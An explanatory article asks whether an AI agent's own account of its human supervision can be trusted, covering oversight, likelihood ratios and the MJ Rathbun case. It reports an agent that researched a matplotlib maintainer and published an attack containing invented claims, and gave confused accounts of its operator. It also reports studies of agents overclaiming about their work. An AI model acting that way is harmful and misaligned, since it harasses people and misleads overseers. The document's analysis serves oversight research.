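# Can an AI agent's own account of its human supervision be trusted?

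## What supervising an AI agent involves, and what the agent can say about it

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, post text or buy goods. Agents now do much of this in public. When one causes harm or does something impressive, people want to know whether a human told it to, approved it or was watching. The quickest way to find out is to ask the agent, which will usually answer. An agent's supervision account is what it says about who instructed, approved, watched or reviewed its actions. The agent can be right about one part of its supervision and wrong about another, so judging its account requires some understanding of what supervision involves.

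### A small example

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop sets up an agent to draft and publish a weekly post on the shop's website. The owner is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up, configures and runs an agent. A mechanic at the shop who types in the requests is the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, similarly distinguishes operators, who build on the company's platform, from users, who interact with what the operators have built. One person can fill both roles, as is usual in hobby projects.

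The model itself only takes in text and puts out text. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that a model has no memory between calls and cannot run a tool, only output a request to use one. The software around the model, called the harness, passes messages to the model, runs the tools and stores whatever the agent will need later.

The shop's owner writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and says to keep the tone friendly and never quote prices. The mechanic then types a request for something about winter tyres. The harness joins the system prompt, a description of the available tools and the mechanic's message into one long text and passes it to the model. This text is called the context window, and it is all the model can read when it produces its next output. The model outputs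 a request to search the web. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the context window and calls the model again. After a few rounds, the model outputs a finished draft and a request to use the publishing tool. Depending on the owner's settings, the harness either publishes the draft immediately or first shows the mechanic an "approve" button.

While the agent works, the harness can write a log, a time-ordered record of messages, tool calls and clicks. The log overlaps with the context window but is separate from it. For example, the log may record the minute at which the mechanic pressed the button, while the model receives only a message that publishing succeeded. If someone asks about the post a week later in a fresh conversation, the model can draw only on what the harness saved and adds to the new context window.

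Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, "The mechanic approved the post" is a sentence in a transcript. Whether the mechanic approved anything is a separate fact, and usually a less clear-cut one than whether a reservation is in a database.

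### Five parts of supervision

Writers on AI often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how management scholars and AI researchers use the two words and proposed a distinction. Control is operational, happens before or during an action, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives against future ones. Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to cover both.

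Supervision of an agent like the one in the shop has five parts, and someone could check each part without knowing about the others.

| Part | In the bicycle shop | Control or oversight | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The owner writes the system prompt and connects the publishing tool | Control | Dated versions of the prompt and settings |
| Instructing | The mechanic asks for a post on winter tyres | Control | The message itself |
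| Approving beforehand | The mechanic presses "approve" on the draft | Control | A record of the click, tied to that exact text |
| Watching | The owner follows the searches and drafts on a screen, ready to stop the agent | Both | Interruptions, or a record of who had the session open |
| Reviewing afterwards | The owner reads the post on Saturday and corrects it | Oversight | Edits, comments, a withdrawn post |

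Setting up is the easiest part of supervision to overlook, because no human needs to be present when it takes effect. Manheim and Homewood count a system prompt that prevents unwanted output as a form of control exercised in advance. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, group setting up and instructing together as "steering". They explain that an instruction settles less than it seems to, because a person who gives an agent a goal also lets it decide how to carry out the task. The mechanic asked for a post about winter tyres. If the post also accuses a rival shop of selling dangerous ones, the agent has added an accusation that the mechanic didn't ask for.

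If nobody approved an agent's actions, it doesn't follow that nobody was supervising it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Harder tasks could account for some of the extra interruptions, as the company acknowledges, and nearly all of the data comes from software work.

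Manheim and Homewood distinguish oversight from control, but real-time monitoring can involve both. They class it as active oversight, but it prevents harm only if the person monitoring can intervene, and intervening is control. For some systems, nobody can intervene in time, either because the agent works too fast or because the person monitoring it does not understand well enough what it is doing.

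A person reviewing an agent's work can check the result and miss mistakes in how the agent produced it. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the final figures fell within tolerance, and anyone who had checked only the figures would have approved the work. Checking how an agent did the work is laborious. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

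### Whether the supervision was any good

Effective oversight takes more than a click on "approve". *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, where computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers tried to define when oversight is effective. They proposed four conditions: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains these in everyday words. The overseer must know enough to recognise a risk, have the means to act on it, be in control of their own conduct (not exhausted or drunk, for example) and be motivated to do the job properly.

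The mechanic could fail any of them. The approval screen might show the headline without the text. Pressing "reject" might not stop a post that the harness has already queued. The request might be the fortieth of the day, or the mechanic might want to go home. Repeated requests are a familiar problem with agents. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, calls the problem confirmation fatigue and thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will plainly not produce safe behaviour.

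The seminar's follow-up paper (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*) adds that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to someone and train them for it. By that definition, an owner who happens to glance at the website is not exercising oversight. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the power to do it. Manheim and Homewood similarly argue that a company cannot show that a system is under meaningful supervision merely by stating that there is a human in the loop. The company has to name the risk and explain how the human's involvement addresses it.

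That standard is a lot to ask of an agent's one-line answer. At best, the agent in the shop can report that an approval arrived, but not whether the mechanic read the post before pressing the button.

### What two short sentences leave open

In the shop, "I acted on my own" could mean that nobody chose the topic, that nobody pressed "approve", that nobody was following along, or that nobody has looked at the post since. It is almost never true of the setup, because somebody connected the publishing tool and wrote the system prompt. If an agent has a standing order to post every Friday and picks the subject itself, it is acting on its own in choosing the subject but following instructions in posting.

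"My operator approved this" is just as vague. The owner might have approved the final text after reading it, agreed to an earlier draft, turned on automatic approval months ago, or seen the post on Saturday and left it up. The person who clicked may even have been the mechanic, who is not the operator. A careful reader of either sentence would ask which part of supervision it refers to, who did it, and which version of the action it covered.

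An agent can also report supervision that never happened, which shifts blame onto someone who did nothing, or deny supervision that took place, which hides a person who was involved and makes the agent look more independent than it was. The dispute over an agent that published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, was largely about the second possibility. Neither error requires an intent to deceive, since a model can fill a gap in its information with something plausible, which psychologists call confabulation.

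To measure human involvement in agents' work, Anthropic had Claude read about a million individual tool calls made by its customers' agents and judge whether a human was involved in each. When staff checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right where it had found no human, but it sometimes found one who was not there. One reason is that a transcript may contain a person's words without that person steering anything, as when an agent moderates someone's comment. Anthropic therefore treats its estimate that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop as an upper bound. It also notes the opposite problem, that an agent that appears to run alone may have a human reviewing its work later, out of view. Claude was judging other agents' records, not reporting on its own supervision, so the error rates do not carry over to agents' accounts of themselves, though the sources of error probably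 do.

### Measuring what an account is worth

Passi and Singh argue that asking an agent to explain why it acted is a poor, if not harmful, substitute for a proper audit, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Their warning is about an agent's reasons. An agent's claim about whether a human approved an action is easier to test in one respect, since an outside record might confirm or refute it. With enough cases in which the truth is known from another source, the reliability of the agent's claims can be measured.

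That number is the likelihood ratio: how probable the statement is if it is true, divided by how probable the same statement is if it is false. For a claim of approval,

likelihood ratio = P(agent says "approved" | approved) ÷ P(agent says "approved" | not approved)

and it acts on the odds directly:

odds of approval after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that a human approved 30% of the agent's posts, and that the agent says "approved" for 95% of those and 40% of the rest. The 95% figure covers only approved posts, so it does not measure how often the agent's claims of approval are true. Out of 1,000 posts, 300 were approved, and the agent says "approved" for 285 of them. It also says "approved" for 280 of the other 700. So 285 of its 565 claims of approval are true, which is about 50%, compared with the 30% of all posts that were approved.

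If the agent makes the false claim for only 5% of unapproved posts, the 280 false claims fall to 35, and 285 of 320 claims are true, or about 89%. If it says "approved" 95% of the time whether or not anyone approved, the chance that a post was approved stays at 30%. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the agent's statement carries no information about approval, however confident it sounds.

| False "approved" rate | Likelihood ratio of "approved" | Chance of approval if the agent says "approved" | Chance of approval if it says "not approved" |
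|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.4 | 50% | 3% |
| 5% | 19 | 89% | 2% |
| 95% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The last column assumes that the agent always gives one answer or the other. The agent in the first row is unreliable when it claims approval but reliable when it denies it, because it rarely denies an approval that it had. Anthropic found the same imbalance in Claude's readings of other agents' records. An agent that tends to deny human involvement would be worth believing only when it admits to some.

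The starting chance also affects the result. If only 10% of posts had approval, the better agent, with its ratio of 19, would raise the chance to about 68% instead of 89%. A reasonable starting chance depends on whether the harness asks for approval by default and how often people in that line of work turn the request off.

An agent's report on each of the five parts has its own likelihood ratio. The mechanic's request is in the context window, so the agent's report of it might have a high ratio. The context window may contain no trace of whether the owner was watching the screen, in which case the agent would give the same answer either way.

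## A disputed case and four ways of reading it

On 10 February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code of matplotlib. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone run an agent on their own computer. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, the change swapped one array function for another in three files, and the agent said this would cut a running time of about 20 microseconds by 36%. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib as a volunteer, closed the proposed change. Within 30 to 40 minutes, the agent had published a blog post attacking him by name.

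Shambaugh explains in his four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he had set this task aside for beginners and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself. In the first post, which Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of, he adds that coding agents had been flooding matplotlib with poor contributions. The project therefore required a human who understood the change to take part in any contribution of new code.

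The agent's post, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", was about 1,100 words long. The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, guessed that he felt threatened, and presented invented details as fact. It then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion, adding "Judge the code, not the coder." An apology dated the same day followed, but the attack stayed online.

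### What the agent wrote about its supervision

The apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer". It is written in the first person and never mentions an operator, so a reader can't tell whether someone told the agent to apologise.

In a later comment on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, the agent responded to the argument that its operator was responsible for what it had done. It agreed that it had an operator, whom it called "MJ (crabby-rathbun)". But MJ was the agent's own name and crabby-rathbun its own GitHub account, so it had named itself as its operator. It then said that MJ had told it to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing", and that this guidance came after the matplotlib incident. It also argued that a boss who corrects an employee only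 afterwards is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, though most people would think the reverse. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against giving it much weight.

The comment makes one checkable claim, about the order of events. A log of the operator's messages would confirm or refute it, but nobody has published one. Even if the claim is true, the agent could have received other guidance earlier, because it wrote only that this particular guidance came afterwards.

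The agent's last contribution was a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which set out parts of its configuration, including its persona file, SOUL.md. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that an agent reads this file at the start of every session. The agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." Either could be true, since OpenClaw's default persona file invites the agent to rewrite it.

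### What the operator wrote

About six days after the attack, someone published an anonymous statement on the agent's blog, claiming to be its operator. *Anonymous User's Two-Week Experience with OpenClaw AI Agent MJ Rathbun*, an aggregator's summary, quotes its opening words, "First, I'm a human typing this post", and Shambaugh reprints long passages in his fourth post. The operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it was doing.

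The operator had told the agent to set its own reminders to find projects, check mentions and answer comments. The operator also told it to blog often, so that they could read about its work instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described their involvement as "five to ten word replies with min supervision".

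The operator admits to three of the five parts of supervision: setting the agent up, giving it standing instructions and looking at some of the results. "You respond, dont ask me" is an instruction not to seek approval. The operator denies only ordering this particular post or approving it before publication.

That denial is garbled at the key point, where three statements run together without punctuation. The operator writes "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" (GH is GitHub), then "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", then "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". The denials on either side make it far more likely that the second statement is missing a "not" than that it is a confession, and Shambaugh takes the whole passage as a denial. Still, the operator is the person best placed to know, and readers have to correct the operator's direct answer before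 they can use it.

The agent and the operator agree that the operator corrected the agent only after the attack, but they differ on what the operator said. The operator claims that, when the agent reported the bad reaction on GitHub, "all I said was" that it should act more professionally. The agent recalled advice about working things out with maintainers and saving tokens. The two may be describing separate messages, or the agent may have turned a five-word remark into something more like a policy.

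The two accounts are also not independent. The operator's statement appeared on the agent's blog, so the operator could evidently post there. The persona file in "My Internals" matches the operator's copy apart from several missing lines at the end. Shambaugh counts the match in favour of the operator's story, though he concedes that the operator may have made the file up. But if one person controlled both posts, the copies would match whether or not the file was genuine.

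### Timestamps, apostrophes and the persona file

Before anyone had claimed the agent, Shambaugh asked his readers to help analyse its activity. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract the data from GitHub. The agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came 8 hours into this period.

No human could have kept that up at a keyboard for 59 hours. Interviewed by Weiss (2026) for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh concluded only that nobody had steered the agent the entire time, and said "there could have been someone steering it part of the time". The attack took up only one or two of those hours.

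The style and speed of the writing also suggest that the agent wrote the post. The agent's posts are full of em-dashes, bold type and short lead-in questions, and keep the same tone throughout, whereas the operator's statement wanders and has spelling mistakes. The operator's apostrophes are curly, as if pasted from a word processor, and the agent's are straight. The agent researched and wrote posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have by hand.

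But an operator who had sent a one-line request for the attack would have left the same timestamps and apostrophes. The day after the attack, Simon Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but added that it is "trivial to prompt your bot into doing these kinds of things". A reader of Shambaugh's blog who signs as Évelyne suspected a human because the attack didn't sound like the rest of the agent's blog. Comparing the attack with the agent's other posts bears more directly on whether someone asked for it than comparing the agent with its operator. But an attack would probably read differently from posts about coding whether or not anyone had asked for it.

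The persona file contains a possible reason why the agent might have attacked Shambaugh unprompted. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Call things out". It also includes the rule "Don't be an asshole", and none of its instructions call for attacks on anyone. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

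Nobody has established who wrote the file's more combative lines. Some contain mistakes that look human, such as "1st ammendment", while others read like AI text. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the line about championing free speech were added or changed. The file includes an instruction for the agent to inform the user whenever it makes an edit. If the agent wrote those lines, it either ignored that instruction or sent a message that the operator missed or forgot.

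### Shambaugh's odds

Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence he gives for it | His odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, review or approval | It apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit a troll; the attack stayed up after the apology, which suggests nobody was attending to the agent; both accounts put the operator's guidance after the event | 75% |
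| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | The operator is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time, and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
| A human posed as an AI | No attack of this kind had happened before, and one study attributes much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to humans posing as bots | 5% |

The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative persona file, or the agent may have gradually made its own file combative by editing it. Shambaugh expects the truth to be a mixture of the two. He also mentions a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which appeared an hour or two after the story began to spread and could have given someone a motive. He thinks opportunists with no connection to the agent probably created it.

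Most of the evidence from timing and style counts against the 5% explanation, since it shows software at work. The gap between 75% and 20% rests on weaker evidence, mainly the two accounts and guesses about motive. For example, Shambaugh takes the attack staying online as a sign that no operator was present. But in his own reconstruction, the operator saw the story go viral and was too interested in the experiment to stop it, so the operator might have left the post up on purpose.

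In March, Shambaugh told Weiss that he found the hands-off story "very plausible, and more probable than not". That is compatible with 75%, though it sounds a little less sure.

People who accept all of these facts can still disagree about how to treat the agent's statements. The four main views lead to different conclusions about MJ Rathbun.

### Set the agent's account aside

A commenter on Hacker News (2026), a discussion site popular with programmers, suspected that a person had been involved at every step and wrote, "I see zero reason to take the bot at its word". Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) defend this attitude more systematically in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They study how coding agents describe their finished work and conclude that agents' final responses "are not reliable accounts of their actions". They would check each claim against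 the record of what the agent did. They count a claim as false if evidence in the agent's own context contradicts it, whether or not the agent meant to mislead.

An agent can produce a statement about its supervision without effort, and anyone who controls its files or accounts can shape that statement or write it themselves. GitHub's record of when each comment appeared is much harder for an operator to alter. Someone who has never measured how often an agent is wrong about its operator can only guess how much weight to give its statement, and a wrong guess could leave them worse off than ignoring it.

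People who hold this view can still use the form of the agent's text and the speed of writing as evidence. The straight apostrophes and the speed are evidence against a human author, whatever the sentences mean. They would discard the content, including the claim that guidance came only after the attack and everything in "My Internals". To be consistent, they should distrust the operator nearly as much, since the operator is anonymous and has a strong motive to play down their own part.

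That leaves the conclusion that software wrote the attack and that nobody outside knows whether a human asked for it. The 75% and the 20% would move closer together. This conclusion is defensible, but Smyth and colleagues had full transcripts to rely on when they discounted what agents told them. The public has no transcript of MJ Rathbun's exchanges with its operator, so setting the agent's account aside means losing one of only two accounts of whether a human asked for the attack.

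### Treat it as weak evidence that can get stronger

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Anthropic and MIT, offers a more hopeful view. The paper examines whether a language model can notice changes that researchers make to its internal activity. It argues that introspection "could allow models to inform humans about their beliefs, goals, and uncertainties", and that the ability "could be substantially amplified in future models". If so, it would be a mistake to dismiss agents' self-reports altogether because today's are poor.

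The paper is about a model's internal states, which don't include an operator's behaviour. Its argument therefore applies only to supervision that leaves a trace in the context window, as a message asking for the attack would have.

The best argument for considering an unreliable agent's account is that it can still change the probabilities. If we consider only the two explanations in which the agent wrote the post, Shambaugh's odds are 75 to 20, or 3.75 to 1, that nobody directed the attack. Those odds already account for the agent's comment that guidance came afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent was 1.5 times as likely to write that comment if nobody had directed the attack as if someone had. Without the comment, the odds would have been 2.5 to 1, so the comment raised the probability that nobody directed the attack from 71% to 79%. If the agent had been reliable enough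 to give its comment a likelihood ratio of 19, the probability would have risen from 71% to 98%.

An agent can also answer within seconds, including when its operator is hiding or refuses to hand over logs, so its account is worth improving even for people who prefer other evidence.

On this view, a reader of the Rathbun case would judge each of the agent's statements separately instead of rejecting them all. The reader would give some weight to the agent's order of events, particularly because the operator gives the same order, but none to its claim to have deployed itself. The line "Or maybe it was written for me" is mildly encouraging, because a witness who admits to not knowing is easier to use than one who always has an answer, though a model might equally produce the line for effect. The reader would lean somewhat more towards an undirected attack than the outside evidence alone would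 justify.

The obvious weakness is that nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of anything MJ Rathbun wrote. There may be no single ratio to measure, because the operator kept switching the agent's underlying model.

### Build records instead

In a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), Schneier's blog post about the case, Daniel Feenberg attributed the dispute to the missing prompt: "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt."

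In his third post, Shambaugh drew a similar lesson and called for policy on "AI identification, operator liability and ownership traceability". He asked whoever ran the agent for the history of its SOUL.md file. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would prove control of the account without relying on the person's word. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of agents on an isolated server, notes that the AI Agent Standards Initiative at NIST, the American standards agency, made agent identity and authorisation priorities in February 2026.

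Records would help because the disputed facts are ordinary. One is whether the operator sent the agent a message between the closing of the request and the publication of the attack. The other is who changed which line of the persona file, and when. A message log and a version history would easily show both, without anyone having to work out what the model knew or whether it was honest. Curtis, a reader of Shambaugh's blog who is building his own agent software, would also have the harness hold every important action until a human approves it. Under his design, he writes, the attack would have waited as a "pending draft" until the operator approved it. He has a product to promote, but his design would have produced the missing record of whether the operator approved the attack.

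Someone who takes this view would decline to give a verdict on MJ Rathbun and would rather prepare for the next case. They might also point out that the operator released a persona file and a statement but no message log. The operator also made sure, by rotating providers, that no AI company held a complete record.

It is less clear how anyone would get such records from people who don't want to keep them. Shambaugh told Weiss that OpenClaw is open source and can run on open-source models, so no central actor can impose guardrails on someone determined to misuse it. For the same reason, no central actor could force an unwilling operator to keep logs. Careful operators would probably keep good records, but a logging requirement would be hardest to enforce on anonymous ones.

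### Ask who deployed the agent

Shambaugh also argues that the question of who decided on the attack gets too much attention. Before anyone had claimed the agent, he wrote that whether such agents come from bad actors or from poor supervision is "a distinction with little difference". After the operator came forward, he still thought "the exact scenario doesn't matter", and he introduced his odds by explaining that people kept asking for them.

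He reaches this conclusion by considering both possibilities. If a human ordered the attack, then one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people and be very hard to trace. If the agent did it unprompted, then software attacked a person who was in its way, and anyone who wanted that result could easily produce it on purpose. The effect on the target is the same in both cases. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, and those readers had reacted to the post itself, regardless of who had thought of it.

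The operator's own admissions are also strong grounds for holding them responsible, whether or not they requested the post. They say they connected the agent to a public blog, told it not to ask before responding, barely supervised it and left it running for six days after the attack. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Actuarial Review's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites, take a similar position on legal responsibility, placing it on the human or company for whom the agent acts.

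On this reading the case is nearly closed. Someone deployed MJ Rathbun, and that person should answer for what it published.

Not all of Shambaugh's readers accepted this. One, who signs as "ag", replied, "I think who actually did it is very important", and argued that people in AI benefit from blurring the line between deliberate abuse and software that misbehaves. The remedies also differ. If the operator ordered the attack, the aim is to deter such operators. If the agent drifted into it, changing OpenClaw's default persona file or requiring approval before publication might prevent the next one. Shambaugh partly concedes the point, writing that the precise degree of autonomy is interesting for safety researchers.

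Holding the deployer responsible also requires knowing who that is. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding this operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to the email provider, and that even these might not produce a name. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists two deployers, an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and MJ Rathbun itself. So people who hold this view also need a record of who deployed the agent, though it would be much smaller than a log of every message.

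### Questions that divide the four views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much it matters to blame the right person. Much of the rest depends on questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Can an agent know what supervision it had? The more of it happens out of the agent's sight, the less better introspection can help.
- Does an agent keep track of who said what? MJ Rathbun gave its own name as its deployer's. An agent that confuses its operator's words with its own could misreport an order even with the order in front of it.
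- When an agent does have the facts, does it report approvals truthfully? The hope of strengthening its testimony depends on this as much as on self-knowledge.
- How far can an operator shape the account? A persona file that tells an agent it is somebody important may also change how it describes its own independence.
- What does the timing of activity reveal? Those who would set the agent's account aside rely heavily on evidence like the 59 hours, which may not be able to exclude one short message.
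- Can logs show who decided? "You respond, dont ask me" would appear in a perfect log, and people could still argue over whether the operator or the agent chose the attack.
- What do signed approvals and attestation add? An operator who keeps the only copy of a log can edit it, so the case for records depends partly on making them hard to forge.
- Who is responsible when the record is silent? If there is a fair way to decide that without knowing who chose the action, Shambaugh is right that the other questions matter less than people think.

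## Whether an agent can know how it was supervised

When someone asks an agent about its supervision, the model can draw on the text in its context window, on memory files and on what it learned in training. Training ended before the agent did anything, so it can provide a general idea of how people run agents, for example that coding agents often ask before acting, but nothing about what the owner of a particular shop did last Friday. Memory files help only once the harness or the agent has loaded them into the context window. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its agents remember only what they save to disk, and "there is no hidden state".

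An agent's knowledge of its supervision therefore depends on which human actions the harness turns into text.

### What reaches the agent

In the bicycle shop, the five parts of supervision would leave these traces:

| Part | What the agent can usually read | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The system prompt and the list of tools | Limits that the harness enforces by itself |
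| Instructing | The mechanic's message | What the owner told the mechanic to ask for |
| Approving beforehand | A typed "yes", or a refusal | Whether a click or an automatic setting let the action through |
| Watching | Interruptions and corrections | Anyone who reads along in silence |
| Reviewing afterwards | Feedback that someone sends back | Silent checks, later edits, discarded drafts |

Even the setup is only partly visible to the agent. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that the harness removes comments before passing the file to the model, so that staff can leave notes for each other. If an owner noted in a comment that a colleague checks every post on Mondays, the agent would not know about the checks unless it opened the file itself.

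An agent may not be able to tell whether a person approved its action. The success message that follows the mechanic's click would be the same if the owner had turned on automatic approval months ago. A refusal is easier to notice because the action fails.

### Why honesty doesn't help with unseen supervision

Suppose that on one Friday the owner follows the agent's work from home, and on another Friday nobody does. The owner never steps in, and everything else is the same. The agent's context window then holds the same text on both days, and an honest agent gives the same answer. Models have some randomness in their output, but the probability of each answer is the same too:

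P(answer | watched) = Σ P(answer | context) × P(context | watched)

The sum runs over every text the agent might have in front of it. If watching does not affect the text, P(context | watched) equals P(context | not watched) for each one, so the two sums are equal and the likelihood ratio is 1. Making the agent more honest or better at introspection would not change this. The accurate answer is "I can't tell". If the agent answers "nobody was watching", that can mean at most that it saw no sign of anyone.

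If a watcher sometimes steps in, an interruption shows that someone was there, and a long silence is weak evidence that nobody was. Anthropic reports that experienced Claude Code users interrupt 9% of turns. If watchers interrupted at that rate and each turn were independent, twenty turns in a row would pass without an interruption about 15% of the time. Real watchers may interrupt more often, because the 9% figure includes turns that nobody watched. But people interrupt less when the work is going well. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. As agents improve, silence probably becomes weaker evidence that nobody is watching.

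Automatic approval makes it harder for an agent to judge how closely it was supervised. The agent sees no approvals and, in most turns, no interruptions, even if the user is reading every line.

### What Claude could infer from 998,481 tool calls

Anthropic's study of customers' agents gives some idea of how much an agent could tell about its supervision from its context. For each of 998,481 tool calls, Claude read the system prompt and conversation history, roughly what the acting agent could see. It judged that 73% of the calls had a human in the loop and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It judged that humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex.

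Staff could not read the customers' data for privacy reasons, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude tended to overcount humans in those checks, which is why Anthropic calls both figures upper bounds.

That label needs a qualification, because the checks can show that Claude overcounted the human involvement visible in the text but can't detect involvement that left no text. If a customer's staff read every email an agent drafts before it goes out, the tool calls might show no human at all. So the true share of actions that a human checked at some point could be higher than 73%.

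An agent asked about its own supervision is in much the same position as Claude was in this study. It may have more information than Claude did about the earlier part of a long session, because Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests, but it has no more information about what happens after its output leaves the harness.

### Fresh sessions and editable notes

Even if an agent knew about its supervision at the time, it may have no record of it when someone asks later. Each Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window. By default, the harness carries over only the instructions that people write in CLAUDE.md and the notes that Claude writes for itself. Claude decides what to note based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation. A preference for one software tool over another would qualify, but the mechanic's approval of last Friday's post probably wouldn't,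 because next week's post doesn't depend on it.

Even when notes exist, the agent may not see them. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its index of notes at the start of a session. OpenClaw loads a long-term memory file and the daily notes from today and yesterday, and the agent has to search for anything older. On larger jobs, an agent may hand work to subagents, helpers with their own context windows, which normally don't receive the main agent's notes. So a subagent sending an email might have no record that a human had approved it.

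Both systems store memory as plain text that the user or the agent can change. OpenClaw also runs a scheduled background process, called dreaming, that merges notes and replaces outdated ones. If an agent finds the line "The owner has approved weekly posts" in its memory, that line might be a note it wrote that day, a later summary of several notes, or something the operator typed in. The agent can read the line accurately and still give a wrong account of its supervision. OpenClaw advises recording who gave a permission and when it expires, and warns that memory "does not enforce policy".

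### Instructions that a summary leaves out

An agent can also lose instructions during a session. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the harness usually has a model summarise the older part and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. OpenClaw's *Compaction* states that the full history stays on disk and that only what the model sees changes. The operator could therefore look up an instruction that the summary omitted, but the agent may have no sign that it existed.

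Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. It can also recover much of what it was building from its files, whereas a rule typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else.

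In a set of programming tasks with three rules against cheating, repeated summarising lost more of the rules. The first summary left out about one on average and the tenth about two, even though the models were instructed to include constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Both are older models, and newer ones may well do better.

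"Wait for my approval" is an instruction about how to work, the kind that summaries often lose. Suppose an honest agent reports any instruction it can still read and otherwise says that nobody gave it one. After one compaction that loses 36% of such instructions, the agent is about 2.8 times as likely to say "nobody told me to wait" if there was no such instruction as if there was. For instructions about what to build, with a 6% loss, the ratio is about 16. The agent would therefore be reliable about what its user asked for, but much less reliable about the conditions attached.

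Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that only 17% of such side conditions survived on average. They used mostly smaller models and planted the conditions in long conversations, many stitched together from unrelated ones, so the 81% is probably a better guide to ordinary coding work with strong models. In one of their datasets, about 90% of conditions survived when the conversation was a tenth as long. Storing the conditions separately from the summary also raised survival above 90%.

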